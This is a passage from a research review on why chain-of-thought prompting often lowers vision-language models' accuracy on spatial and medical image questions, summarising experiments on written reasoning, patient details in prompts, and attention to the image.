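| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 65.6% | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4% | 67.8% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.0% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.8% | 69.9% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | 60.6% | −1.2 |

CoT lowered the average score of all eight open models. Kancheti and colleagues put the typical loss at 3%, but the average loss across these eight models is 2.3 points. LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3-8B reduce the average loss because they already scored close to the 38.8% expected from random guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

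The GPT models are the exceptions. Three gained half a point or less, and two lost about a point. Changes this small and mixed look more like no effect, though Kancheti and colleagues see the same trend as in the open models. The GPT-5 models also reason by default, so the plain prompt may not have stopped them from reasoning first.

The averages weight each set equally, although V*Bench has 191 questions and 3DSRBench about 5,200. On 3DSRBench, CoT raised accuracy for GPT-4o and five of the eight open models. InternVL3.5-38B had the largest loss, and missing answers may explain part of it. More than half of its drop comes from two sets. On one of them, MMSI-Bench, its accuracy fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, which is lower than random guessing would normally score.

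The other eight are reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With their own CoT prompts, seven of them scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with the plain prompt. Only Vision-G1 scored higher, at 63.3% against 62.7%. ViGoRL and TreeVGR scored 2.0 and 1.6 points lower, even though they were trained specifically for spatial reasoning.

This comparison changes both the training and the prompt. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B also received a CoT prompt, it scored 59.7%, and six of the eight reasoning models beat that. Their training apparently improved their written reasoning, but in most cases it only made up for the accuracy the base model lost by writing out its reasoning.

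Six of the eight also scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher with the plain prompt than with their own CoT prompts. GThinker scored 23 points lower with the plain prompt because, on many questions, it printed blank lines until it reached the output limit.

### What models describe in a blank image

Kancheti and colleagues then replaced every image with a plain grey one of the same size. With the original answer options, seven of the eight reasoning models still scored 41% to 44%, a few points above guessing. A second version, No-Image++, kept the grey images and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which is the correct answer to every question.

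Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time with the plain prompt but only 43% of the time with a CoT prompt. LLaVA-1.6's rate fell from 86% to 33%, and InternVL3-8B's from 68% to 51%. The reasoning models ranged from 48% for VL-Rethinker to 6% for GThinker.

One question is where a cave is in relation to some trees. Given only the blank grey image, ViGoRL wrote that the cave entrance "appears to be at the bottom of the image", gave its coordinates as (300, 450), and answered that it was below the trees. The model seems to have relied on where caves and trees would be expected to be.

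The prompts explain some of this. ViGoRL's prompt requires coordinates and instructs the model to select "the most relevant option" if the answer is unclear. The grading may also have missed some correct replies, because ViGoRL's prompt requests the option's text, not its letter. Kancheti and colleagues used a language model to match replies to options, with an instruction to record no answer when a reply amounts to "Cannot determine" without naming a letter. Neither problem seems likely to explain the large drops in the three ordinary models, whose CoT prompt had no instruction to pick an option when the answer was unclear and whose questions asked for a letter.

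A model that invents details for a blank image may still use a real one. No-Image++ shows that CoT makes models decline less often, but it can't show why they lose accuracy when the image is present.

### Length, format and forgetting

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, looked for the cause in 15 open VLMs and six closed ones. The questions have two options, and many are about which of two objects is in front or closer. For the open models, Zhang avoided the usual problems with answer extraction by adding "Answer: (" to the text and comparing the probabilities of the two letters. The added text came right after the question in direct answering, and after up to 512 tokens of the model's reasoning in CoT.

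On the main set of 2,850 questions, CoT clearly lowered accuracy for six of eight models and raised it for one. Zhang tested three explanations unrelated to the content of the reasoning: the extra tokens, the format of the conversation, and the model making less use of the image.

| Model | Direct | CoT | Filler text, then a new turn | CoT, then the image again | CoT, then image and question again |
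|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% | 72.0% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4% | 67.2% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 87.6% | 91.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3% | 85.8% | 84.0% | 85.9% | 86.5% |

The filler was sentences about the history of papermaking, cut to the same length as the model's own reasoning. When the answer came right after it, accuracy fell by up to 9 points, because the filler made models favour one of the answer letters. When Zhang ended the model's turn after the filler and asked for the answer in a new one, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering, so the number of tokens can't explain the larger losses. Ending the turn after real reasoning changed accuracy by less than half a point,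 which rules out the turn format as an explanation.

If the models had lost information about the image while reasoning, showing it again should have helped. That added at most 0.8 points, and repeating both the image and the question added at most 1.5. The content of the reasoning must therefore be responsible, at least for short CoT. A later section covers attention to the image in longer chains.

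### How one false sentence decides the answer

In one pair of computer-drawn pictures, a hexagon and another shape overlap, and the pictures differ only in which shape is in front. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, its answer changed with the picture. With CoT, it wrote that the hexagon was "on top" and answered "yes" both times.

Zhang also measured the probability of the correct option after each sentence of the reasoning. In one example from Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 0.85 to 0.00 after a single false sentence.

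In 418 of 431 scenes with overlapping shapes, the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, stated a relation between the shapes before any concluding sentence. The relation was true in 257 of those scenes (61.5%) and false in 161. The final answer almost always agreed with it, whether it was true (256 of 257) or false (157 of 161). The model therefore got 260 of the 418 scenes right (62.2%), including 4 where its answer departed from a false relation. When it answered directly, it got 83.0% of the same scenes right.

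More generally, let W be the share of written relations that are true, and let a_T and a_F be how often the answer agrees with a true and a false relation. Then

accuracy with CoT = a_T × W + (1 − a_F) × (1 − W).

When a_T and a_F are both close to 1, this is almost the same as W. The written sentence acts like an outside hint that the model nearly always follows.

Zhang divides the process into three stages. In the first, writing changes which visual cues the model relies on. Zhang measured this with drawn scenes in which overlap, but not size or height, shows which shape is in front. When answering directly, four of the seven smaller models named the lower shape as the closer one 85% to 96% of the time. Choosing the lower object often works for photographs of objects on the ground, but in these scenes it is right only half the time. After written reasoning, all 13 models tested relied on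 this rule less, and the four that had relied on it most gained up to 5 points.

Writing first can also weaken a cue that works. Qwen3-VL-32B judged overlaps with 96.3% accuracy when answering directly, but only 90.3% with CoT. The 431 scenes above are an extreme case because the front shape was always drawn larger, so always picking the shape with the larger visible area would be right 98% of the time. Some of Qwen3-VL-8B's 21-point loss may therefore come from no longer using the size cue, rather than from misdescribing overlaps it had read correctly.

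Zhang pooled the seven smaller models' results on three sets of drawn scenes. CoT turned 3,014 right answers into wrong ones and 2,502 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 512 out of almost 20,000 answers, or 2.6 percentage points. In 57% of the answers that became wrong, the last relation the model wrote was false. Most of these false relations agreed with the suggestion in the question, as in the hexagon example.

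The models had often encoded the right relation anyway. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three models at the moment they wrote the relation, and it identified the true order of the shapes with about 90% accuracy. But adjusting the internal states toward the true order didn't improve the models' answers, so it is unclear whether they could have used the information.

In the second stage, the model relies on the sentence it has written instead of the image. A model can reasonably follow its own reasoning, so Zhang tested whether the image still affected the answer once the reasoning was written. For 151 photographs with a question about left and right, Zhang kept the model's reasoning without its conclusion and replaced each photograph with its mirror image, which reversed the correct answer.

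When seven models answered directly, mirroring the photograph changed how often they gave the original answer by 70 points on average. With the old reasoning in place, mirroring changed it by only 3 points. The models never overrode any of the 125 false relations they had written. Swapping which of two pasted objects was in front had an effect of 20 points with direct answering and 3 points with the old reasoning in place.

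The written reasoning doesn't always override the image completely, and the result depends on how much of the conclusion Zhang removed from that reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-32B on drawn shapes, swapping the image had an effect of 0.1 points after the basic cut and 24 points after the strictest one, still far below the 93 points with direct answering.

Editing the reasoning gives more direct evidence that the sentence is the cause. When Zhang replaced the model's first statement about the shapes with the true one, an oracle hint, and let it continue, accuracy was 14 to 35 points higher than with direct answering in five of six models. Replacing the statement with a neutral sentence didn't help, because the models went on to make new errors.

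The third stage is the conclusion, which can be wrong even when the written relation is true. Such errors account for another 24% of the losses. Most involve a reversed question, such as "Is K behind F?" after the model has written "F is in front of K". Models got 29.5% of such questions wrong, compared with 2.4% when the question repeated the written relation. For Molmo-7B-D, these errors made up most of the losses. They are errors of language rather than vision, and the image could have helped only if the model had checked it again before answering.

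### Why frontier models escape the loss

Zhang gave the six closed models a harder set of 576 questions, with thinner overlaps, blur and distracting shapes. The first two columns of the table give accuracy. The last two show how strongly the answer depended on the image, where 100 means that the answer changed every time the order of the shapes changed.

| Model | Direct | CoT | Image effect, reasoning rewritten | Image effect, old reasoning kept |
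|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7% | 96.9% | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 93.2% | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 73 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4% | 78.8% | 58 | 1 |
| HY4 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 44 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0% | 59.4% | 21 | 3 |

CoT didn't significantly reduce any closed model's ability to tell the two orders apart, mainly because the models' written relations were about as accurate as their direct answers. Qwen3.8-Max, HY4 and DeepSeek followed their old reasoning as closely as the open models did, yet CoT hurt them little or not at all. The comparison between CoT and direct answers is less clean than for open models, since most closed models reasoned privately even when they answered "directly".

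Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude followed the new image even when it contradicted their earlier text. Zhang calls this re-grounding and considers it the step that open models lack. But Zhang had switched reasoning off in the three models that didn't do it, while Claude and GPT-6 Astra reasoned privately before nearly all of these answers. Gemini's output doesn't show whether it did. Re-grounding may therefore come from reasoning just before answering, and the other three models might also do it with reasoning switched on. On easier scenes, though, GPT-6 Astra followed the new image in all 59 cases where it used no private reasoning, so reasoning isn't always necessary.

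Re-grounding also seems better at detecting a changed image than at correcting a mistake. On the 17 questions where Claude itself had written a false relation, it repeated the wrong answer more than half the time when shown the same picture again.

### Better instructions and training

If the kind of text matters, a different instruction might avoid the problem. Wang and Xu (*Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, 2026) asked ten open models which quarter of an image contained an object. They altered each model's internal state at the word for the object to resemble the state for an object in another quarter, then measured whether the model's preferred answer letter changed to match.

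The change had a clear effect in all ten models when the prompt told them to reply with the letter only. The effect almost disappeared in eight of them with "Let's think step by step", but it returned in every model when the prompt asked it to describe where it saw the object. The last two prompts both call for text before the answer, so the amount of text can't explain the difference between them.

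However, Wang and Xu read off the model's preferred letter right after the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. When they repeated the test on three models, this time just before the answer, the altered position influenced the probabilities again. The information may have been delayed more than blocked.

An effect inside the model also doesn't guarantee better answers. Zhang tried two prompts that put perception first, and on photographs their average accuracy was 2 and 4 points below direct answering. Having the model fill in a form with each object's position and which object was in front didn't reliably beat direct answering either.

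Training worked better in a pilot with one model. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on drawn scenes paired with the model's own written reasoning, and rewarded the answer that matched the picture even when the reasoning was wrong. When the photographs were mirrored but the old reasoning was kept, the effect of the image rose from 1 point before training to 91 after. The loss from CoT on the main questions shrank from 3 points to almost nothing.

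### Is the harm general?

Zhang's results support the claim that CoT harms spatial answers when the spatial relation the model writes is less accurate than its direct answer. This claim is narrower than the title of the study by Kancheti and colleagues, which suggests that CoT harms spatial answers in general. For small open models and photographs, the written relation is usually less accurate. Zhang compared written relations with direct answers on 13 combinations of model and depth benchmark, and the written relations were less accurate in 11. The difference in accuracy predicted how much CoT changed accuracy to within 1.3 points on average.

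This success is partly guaranteed, because if answers nearly always follow the sentence, accuracy with CoT has to be close to the accuracy of the sentence. The account also explains a loss but can't forecast one from the question alone, since we have to run the CoT prompt to find out how accurate the sentences are.

The better evidence for the narrower claim is that CoT helps models whose written relations are more accurate than their direct answers. Three such models gained on the drawn scenes without a size or height cue: InternVL3.5-38B by 11.6 points, and the reasoning models MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking by 5.7 and 8.2. If writing first were harmful in general, these models would not have gained.

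The two studies also agree more than their framing suggests. Outside the scenes where size gives away the answer, Zhang's eight models lost an average of 2.0 points on the main set, close to the 2.3 points lost by Kancheti and colleagues' eight open models. Both studies found losses on BLINK, a set of basic perception questions, for nearly every model. On 3DSRBench, most of Kancheti and colleagues' models gained, while Zhang found gains on questions about which object is higher and no reliable change on questions about which is closer.

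Without CoT, InternVL3-8B got 57% of the 3D questions in CV-Bench right in the larger study but about 85% in Zhang's. A problem with the set-up probably lowered the first figure, so the model's tiny loss in the table isn't evidence that CoT does little to hurt its accuracy.

Other results vary with the question and the model. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested CoT on InternVL3-78B and Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports a reliable gain only for questions about orientation. On the photographs in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), which people find very easy, reasoning models did surprisingly well and other models mostly failed. That comparison can't isolate the effect of writing before answering, because reasoning models also differ in their training.

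Zhang's account has been tested mainly on questions with two options and a single relation. It may matter less for tasks such as route planning, where the model must combine many relations and direct answering might fail altogether. On two benchmarks with several images per question, CoT made almost no difference on average, although when a statement was false, the answer still agreed with it about 90% of the time.

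Evaluators can score the spatial relation a model writes separately from its answer. *SpatialChain* (2026) makes this possible for GQA questions by attaching to each a chain of reasoning steps based on annotations of the objects in the image. A model can then get credit for its answer but fail the reasoning check, for example if it guessed that a cup was on a table because cups usually are.

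## Medical images: reasoning prompts and patient details

Reading a scan usually requires noticing a subtle sign, such as a faint shadow on a lung, and knowing which disease it suggests. A CoT prompt might help a model with the diagnosis, but it could also lead the model to describe the shadow wrongly. Doctors normally know the patient's age, sex and symptoms before they look at the scan, and these details act as keyword hints when they are included in a prompt.

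### Direct answers did better

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared direct answering with CoT on five sets of medical questions: VQA-RAD and SLAKE (mostly radiology), Path-VQA (pathology), PMC-VQA (figures from journal articles) and OmniMedVQA (a broad mix). Of the models tested, Lingshu and Hulu-Med are trained for medicine and the others are general. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets.

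| Model | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Direct answering scored higher than CoT in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was InternVL3 on Path-VQA, where CoT was ahead by less than 0.1 points. On average, CoT lowered scores by 6 points, or by 4.6 without Hulu-Med.

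Formatting could explain some of this. The direct prompt specified "a single word or phrase", while the CoT prompt required a final answer in a box and set no limit on its length. A long answer to an open-ended question is less likely to match the recorded one. But the average loss was also 6 points on PMC-VQA, which is multiple choice. With the same two prompts, CoT did better than direct prompting when Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on five general sets, including MathVista, so the prompts don't always put CoT at a disadvantage.

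### Is perception the bottleneck?

Wu and colleagues blame a "medical perception bottleneck". They argue that medical findings are subtle and need specialised vocabulary, so a model that reasons in writing often starts from a vague or wrong description of the scan, a step that direct answering skips. Zhang found much the same mechanism in experiments on overlapping shapes.

If this is right, help with perception should benefit CoT more than direct answering. Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on SLAKE, the only one of the five datasets that marks the relevant region of each image. They added the coordinates of a box around that region, an expert-level model's description of the image, or both.

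| Model | Prompt | No help | Description | Box and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct | 71.9% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| | CoT | 66.2% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 74.0% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| | CoT | 68.7% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | Direct | 82.0% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| | CoT | 75.8% | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Direct | 87.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| | CoT | 63.2% | 71.8% | 77.9% |

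The box alone added 7 to 9 points to CoT for InternVL3, Lingshu and Hulu-Med, but at most 4.3 points to direct answering. This is fairly good evidence for the account, because a box marks a place without naming what is there. It could still reveal the answer to a question about location.

The description is a weaker test because it may contain the answer, as PromptCap's captions often did. An answer in the prompt would raise accuracy regardless of what caused the earlier errors, and it would help most where accuracy was lowest. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) leaves captions out of its main tests on PMC-VQA for this reason. Wu and colleagues did not give models the description without the image, which would have checked for this problem.

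They also say that the combined help reverses the ranking of the two prompts for three models, but the differences are 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is a tie. Help with perception removed the loss from CoT for these models, but there is no sign that reasoning then added anything. Hulu-Med still scored almost 11 points lower with CoT, so it probably has another problem too. Its training may favor short answers, or its direct answers may rely on associations from medical text, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

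In another test, they gradually blurred the images in OmniMedVQA. Accuracy fell faster with CoT than with direct answering, and it also fell further with CoT when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. This fits their account, but a model that reasons may also be more likely to write that it can't make out the image. That reply would count as wrong, whereas a one-word answer might be correct by chance. False boxes and descriptions severely lowered accuracy with CoT, but this mainly confirms that models follow hints.

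*MedProb* (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from a model's internal states. In some cases, the classifier was right when the model had reasoned its way to a wrong answer. In one of these, the model correctly described a lobed shape and a cartilage-like colour, but its written reasoning misinterpreted them and led to a false diagnosis. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on up to 1,000 labelled examples.

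There is therefore stronger evidence that CoT hurts performance on medical questions than there is for why it does. Radiologists could help separate errors of perception from errors of interpretation by grading a model's description of the image separately from its diagnosis.

### Age, sex and complaint

The best-controlled test of adding patient details to the prompt used GPT-4V, a model now of historical interest. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) gave it 206 images with clear findings from a German university hospital, showing it each image twice in separate conversations. One prompt was only "What is the most likely diagnosis?" The other also gave the type of image and the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

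When Huppertz and colleagues gave GPT-4V patient details, its accuracy rose from 8.3% (17 correct diagnoses) to 29.1% (60). Correct diagnoses rose from 2 to 17 out of 60 on CT scans, and from 3 to 16 out of 26 on angiograms, which show blood vessels. Accuracy with the details was 63.6% when the researchers included correct diagnoses among the alternatives that GPT-4V listed in a follow-up. This isn't comparable with the 8.3%, because they didn't ask for alternatives when they withheld the details.

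They then took 47 images that GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly only when given the patient details, and replaced each with a normal image of the same kind, keeping the details unchanged. GPT-4V recognised only 4 of the 47 replacements as normal, so most of its earlier correct diagnoses probably did not depend much on the image. The wording of the question may have contributed to these errors, since asking for the most likely diagnosis suggests that something is wrong, much as asking about a logo suggests that there is a cap.

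Bayes' rule explains how such details can raise accuracy without any improvement in reading the image. If v is the image, c the patient details, and D and E two possible diagnoses, then

P(D | v, c) / P(E | v, c) = [P(D | c) / P(E | c)] × [P(v | D, c) / P(v | E, c)].

The first bracket compares the diagnoses using the patient details alone, and the second is what the image adds. For a model that can't read the image, the second bracket is effectively 1, but the details can still make the right diagnosis the most likely one. One patient was a 66-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness and a fast heartbeat. These symptoms suggest a blocked artery in the lung even without the scan, and GPT-4V gave that diagnosis only when the prompt included them.

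Patient details in the prompt can also mislead a model. GPT-4V recognised a dislocated shoulder from an X-ray alone. When the prompt added that the patient was a 58-year-old man with shoulder pain, the model instead diagnosed rotator cuff impingement, a common cause of such pain.

Some of the gain may have come from including the image type in the prompt. With it, GPT-4V misidentified the image type or body part 9 times instead of 56.

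### Licensing exams

Medical exam questions often include a patient's history. Nakao, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, tested GPT-4V on 108 questions with and without their images. On the 98 clinical questions, which describe a patient, it scored 78% from the text alone and 71% with the images. Adding the images changed 5 answers from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). On the other 10, general questions with little text, it got 2 right without images and 3 with them, where guessing among the five options would get about 2 right.

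*Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4V on 150 US medical licensing exam questions with images from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students. AMBOSS supplies a hint for each question, usually a short expert description of the image. The hints raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 60% to 84% on questions for the first step of the exam, from 64% to 86% for the second, and from 66% to 88% for the third.

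That is an increase from 95 to 129 correct answers, so the hints must have corrected at least 34 of the 55 errors. Yang and colleagues say elsewhere that the hints corrected 22, which doesn't fit their accuracy figures.

They checked that no hint stated the answer outright, but these are still oracle hints, because an expert who knew the answer had already read the image for the model. The gain fits their finding that 42 of the 55 wrong answers came with a misreading of the image. It also suggests that GPT-4V already had much of the medical knowledge needed to answer correctly when the findings were given in words.

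GPT-4V used the image at least sometimes. In one case it correctly chose a blocked lung artery over pneumonia, citing a sign on the X-ray, but switched to pneumonia when Yang and colleagues removed the image.

### Newer models

Images now help more, though on many tests models can still get most of their score from the text alone. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 233 questions from Japan's radiology board exam. Adding images raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 59% to 70%, a clear gain, and raised that of OpenAI's o3 from 67% to 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 67.6% without images and 80.9% with them on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

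A high score without images needn't come from medical reasoning. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat the leading VLMs and human radiologists on held-out questions.

In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on RadM-Bench. They asked for ranked diagnoses without giving answer options and scored the diagnoses from 0 to 3. Adding images chosen by radiologists to the patient's history improved all ten models' scores. o3's score rose from 0.48 to 1.14 on public teaching cases, but only from 0.59 to 0.79 on routine hospital cases.

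Reasoning models showed a similar contrast. With images, o3 scored much higher than GPT-4o on the teaching cases (1.14 against 0.81) but only slightly higher on the hospital cases (0.79 against 0.77). The teaching cases had been online for years, so some models may have been trained on them.

Models can also read some medical images without any context. In *Performance of multimodal large language models*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) report that ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5% on 208 medical-school exam questions with the context removed. Hospital images are harder. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), the group behind the GPT-4V study, ran a similar test on seven other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, between December 2024 and March 2025. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, they report that patient details raised average accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%, but they warn against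 taking the gain as better visual understanding.

### When the text is wrong

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% and 68% from the image alone, and both scored 83% from the accompanying text alone. With text and image together, both still scored 83%. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, their accuracy fell to 18% and 17%.

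Those last figures are about what a model that ignored the image would score. If the text points to the right answer 83% of the time, text from an opposite patient should do so about 17% of the time. Relying on the text is reasonable when it is the better guide, but these models relied on it almost completely, and telling them to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. They were much better at ignoring irrelevant text. Five unrelated or outdated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered their accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

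*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared several sources of text on 240 chest X-rays. Models chose one of 12 labels, so random guessing would score 8.3%. A radiologist checked the texts and approved false versions that pointed to a specific wrong label.

| What the model receives | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 30.4% | 21.2% | 28.3% |
| With the real reason for the scan | 37.1% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
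| With a false reason for the scan | 27.9% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| With a note based on the current report | 70.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| With a false version of that note | 10.8% | 11.7% | 10.4% |

Giving the models the reason for the scan, a detail a doctor would have, had a modest effect. The notes had a far larger effect because they almost named the finding. Across ten models, adding the false note changed 78% of the answers that had been right from the X-ray alone, and 85% of the new answers matched the false label. Given the low scores, some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses. The models also had to reply with a single letter. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 switched less often when the prompt addressed conflicts between text and image.

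### Which details are fair

Radiologists routinely read a scan together with the reason it was ordered and any earlier reports. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model would reach the right diagnosis in a clinic should therefore give the model the same information. Without it, the evaluation would underestimate the model and compare it unfairly with doctors.

Age, sex, complaint and earlier reports existed before anyone read the current image. This usefully distinguishes them from the AMBOSS hints and the notes based on the current report, which someone could write only after interpreting the image.

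Even with fair patient details, an evaluator needs a text-only baseline to measure how well a model reads images. On the 98 Japanese clinical questions, GPT-4V got 6 fewer answers right with the images than without them, a drop of about 6 points, while on the *New England Journal* cases, adding the images raised GPT-5's score by 13 points. The evaluator can then pair the same details with a normal image, as Huppertz and colleagues did, to check whether the model would have made the same diagnosis regardless of the scan.

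## What happens as written reasoning grows longer

Reasoning models write long chains whether or not the prompt asks for them, so evaluators have to decide how much reasoning to allow and of what kind. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 23 steps per question for the open model VL-Rethinker in *Thinking Past the Answer*. A chain that long gives a model more room to work out an answer, but it also puts a lot of text between the image and the answer, and any sentence of that text can be wrong.

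### Attention to the relevant part of the image

When a model processes a token, attention gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the model takes from it, and the weights add up to 1. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and different heads can give weight to different parts of an image.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, argue that CoT prompts scatter this attention. They used 1,450 questions from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, with boxes marking the region needed for each answer. They tested seven models with three prompts. One asked for a direct answer, one for step-by-step reasoning, and a "region-guided" prompt steered the model towards the part of the image relevant to the question.

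Their measure is a ratio:

focus = average attention to image tokens in the relevant region / average attention to all image tokens.

If a price tag covers 4% of the image tokens and receives 12% of the attention that goes to the image, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the tag receives attention in proportion to the number of tokens it covers.

The ratio was lowest with the reasoning prompt, higher with the direct prompt and highest with the region-guided one. Direct answering was also more accurate than reasoning, and the region-guided prompt improved accuracy. In most of the failures Peng and colleagues examined, the model described the scene mostly correctly but often described things irrelevant to the question.

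However, they measured the ratio at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so it measures how the instruction affects attention but not what happens during a long chain. They also found higher ratios for correct answers than for wrong ones, but a large, legible sign would probably be easier both to locate and to read.

Their evidence that focused heads matter is stronger. Focused heads give the image a lot of attention and concentrate it in a small area. Blocking these heads' access to the image cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 86.9% to 40.5%, while blocking the same number of random heads left it at 87.0%.

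They then used these heads to correct the model's attention while it wrote its reply, in three steps:

1. Average the attention maps of the focused heads, and subtract the map of other heads that mostly attend to uninformative background.
2. Treat the image tokens that are still above a threshold as relevant to the question.
3. Increase the focused heads' attention to those tokens, and rescale the weights so that the total stays the same.

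The correction needs no training and no marked boxes. It raised accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 1.2 points across all 12. Half of the gain came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HaloQuest, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 74.0%. HaloQuest tests whether models invent things about an image. Without that result, the average gain is 0.7 points. Peng and colleagues don't give scores for direct answers on these benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the loss from CoT the correction recovers. If scattered attention were the main cause of that loss, correcting it should have raised accuracy more.

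### Cutting off the image

Another way to test whether a model needs the image during its reasoning is to take the image away partway through. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this inside Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B by setting the attention from chosen text tokens to all image tokens to zero, either from a certain layer upward or from a certain point in the reply onward. Whatever the model had computed before the cut stayed in place, including any information about the image that the question's tokens had already absorbed.

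In the simplest task, the image shows six or seven coloured shapes and the models must count the blue ones. When the models answered directly, blocking the reply's access to the image made little difference, as long as the question's tokens had had access to it. With CoT, blocking access from the start of the reply lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on a set of 50 scenes.

When Osaka and colleagues kept the CoT prompt but forced the reply to begin with "Answer:", the large loss disappeared, so the instruction itself wasn't responsible. This is probably because the question's tokens collect roughly the information needed for a direct answer, in this case a count, while a written list of the shapes requires details that the model hasn't yet extracted.

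The image was no longer necessary once the text contained those details. When the prompt listed every shape with its colour, the cut did little harm. The same list without the colours didn't prevent the harm, and neither did unrelated text of the same length.

To test text that the model writes itself, they used a two-part task. They first gave the model a question asking which quarter of the image contained the only red triangle, together with the correct answer. The model then had to count the blue objects in that quarter, which always held the triangle and two other objects, so the count depended on the colours of those two. Cutting access to the image just before Qwen wrote the first of these colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, or 16 of 96 scenes. Cutting it after Qwen had written enough to determine the count did not lower accuracy across 85 scenes.

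Swapping the image gave the same pattern. Replacing the internal data for the image with data from a recoloured version moved answers towards the new count if done before the colours were in the text, but had no visible effect if done afterwards.

The model also preserves information about the image outside the text. In another test, Osaka and colleagues gave Qwen the same first 64 tokens of a reply under two conditions, then cut off its access to the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the question's tokens had had access to the image, and from 80% to 66% when they hadn't. The words were identical, so the difference must come from what the model had computed while processing the question and those words.

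These results come from small sets of drawn scenes, and the before-and-after comparison covers only one model. That comparison also can't show that writing the colours made the image unnecessary, because the model may already have reached an answer by then. On photographs from GQA, cutting off access to the image after the question did little harm even without a description, provided the question's tokens had access. Some questions about real images may therefore require almost no access to the image after the question ends.

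### How both accounts can be true

Peng and colleagues attribute CoT's failures to a loss of focus on the image, whereas Osaka and colleagues found that a model can often do without the image once it has written down the relevant details. The two findings are compatible because they concern different moments. The focus ratio measures attention at the end of the question. In the cutting experiments, blocking access to the image while the model processed the question lowered accuracy even when the image remained available later, so this moment matters. A prompt that scatters attention at that point could do harm, although the model can still extract details from the image while it writes.

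The accounts differ more on when a correction would help. Peng and colleagues increase attention to the relevant region throughout the reply. If Osaka and colleagues are right, this should help mainly before the model has written down the necessary details. Neither group tested this.

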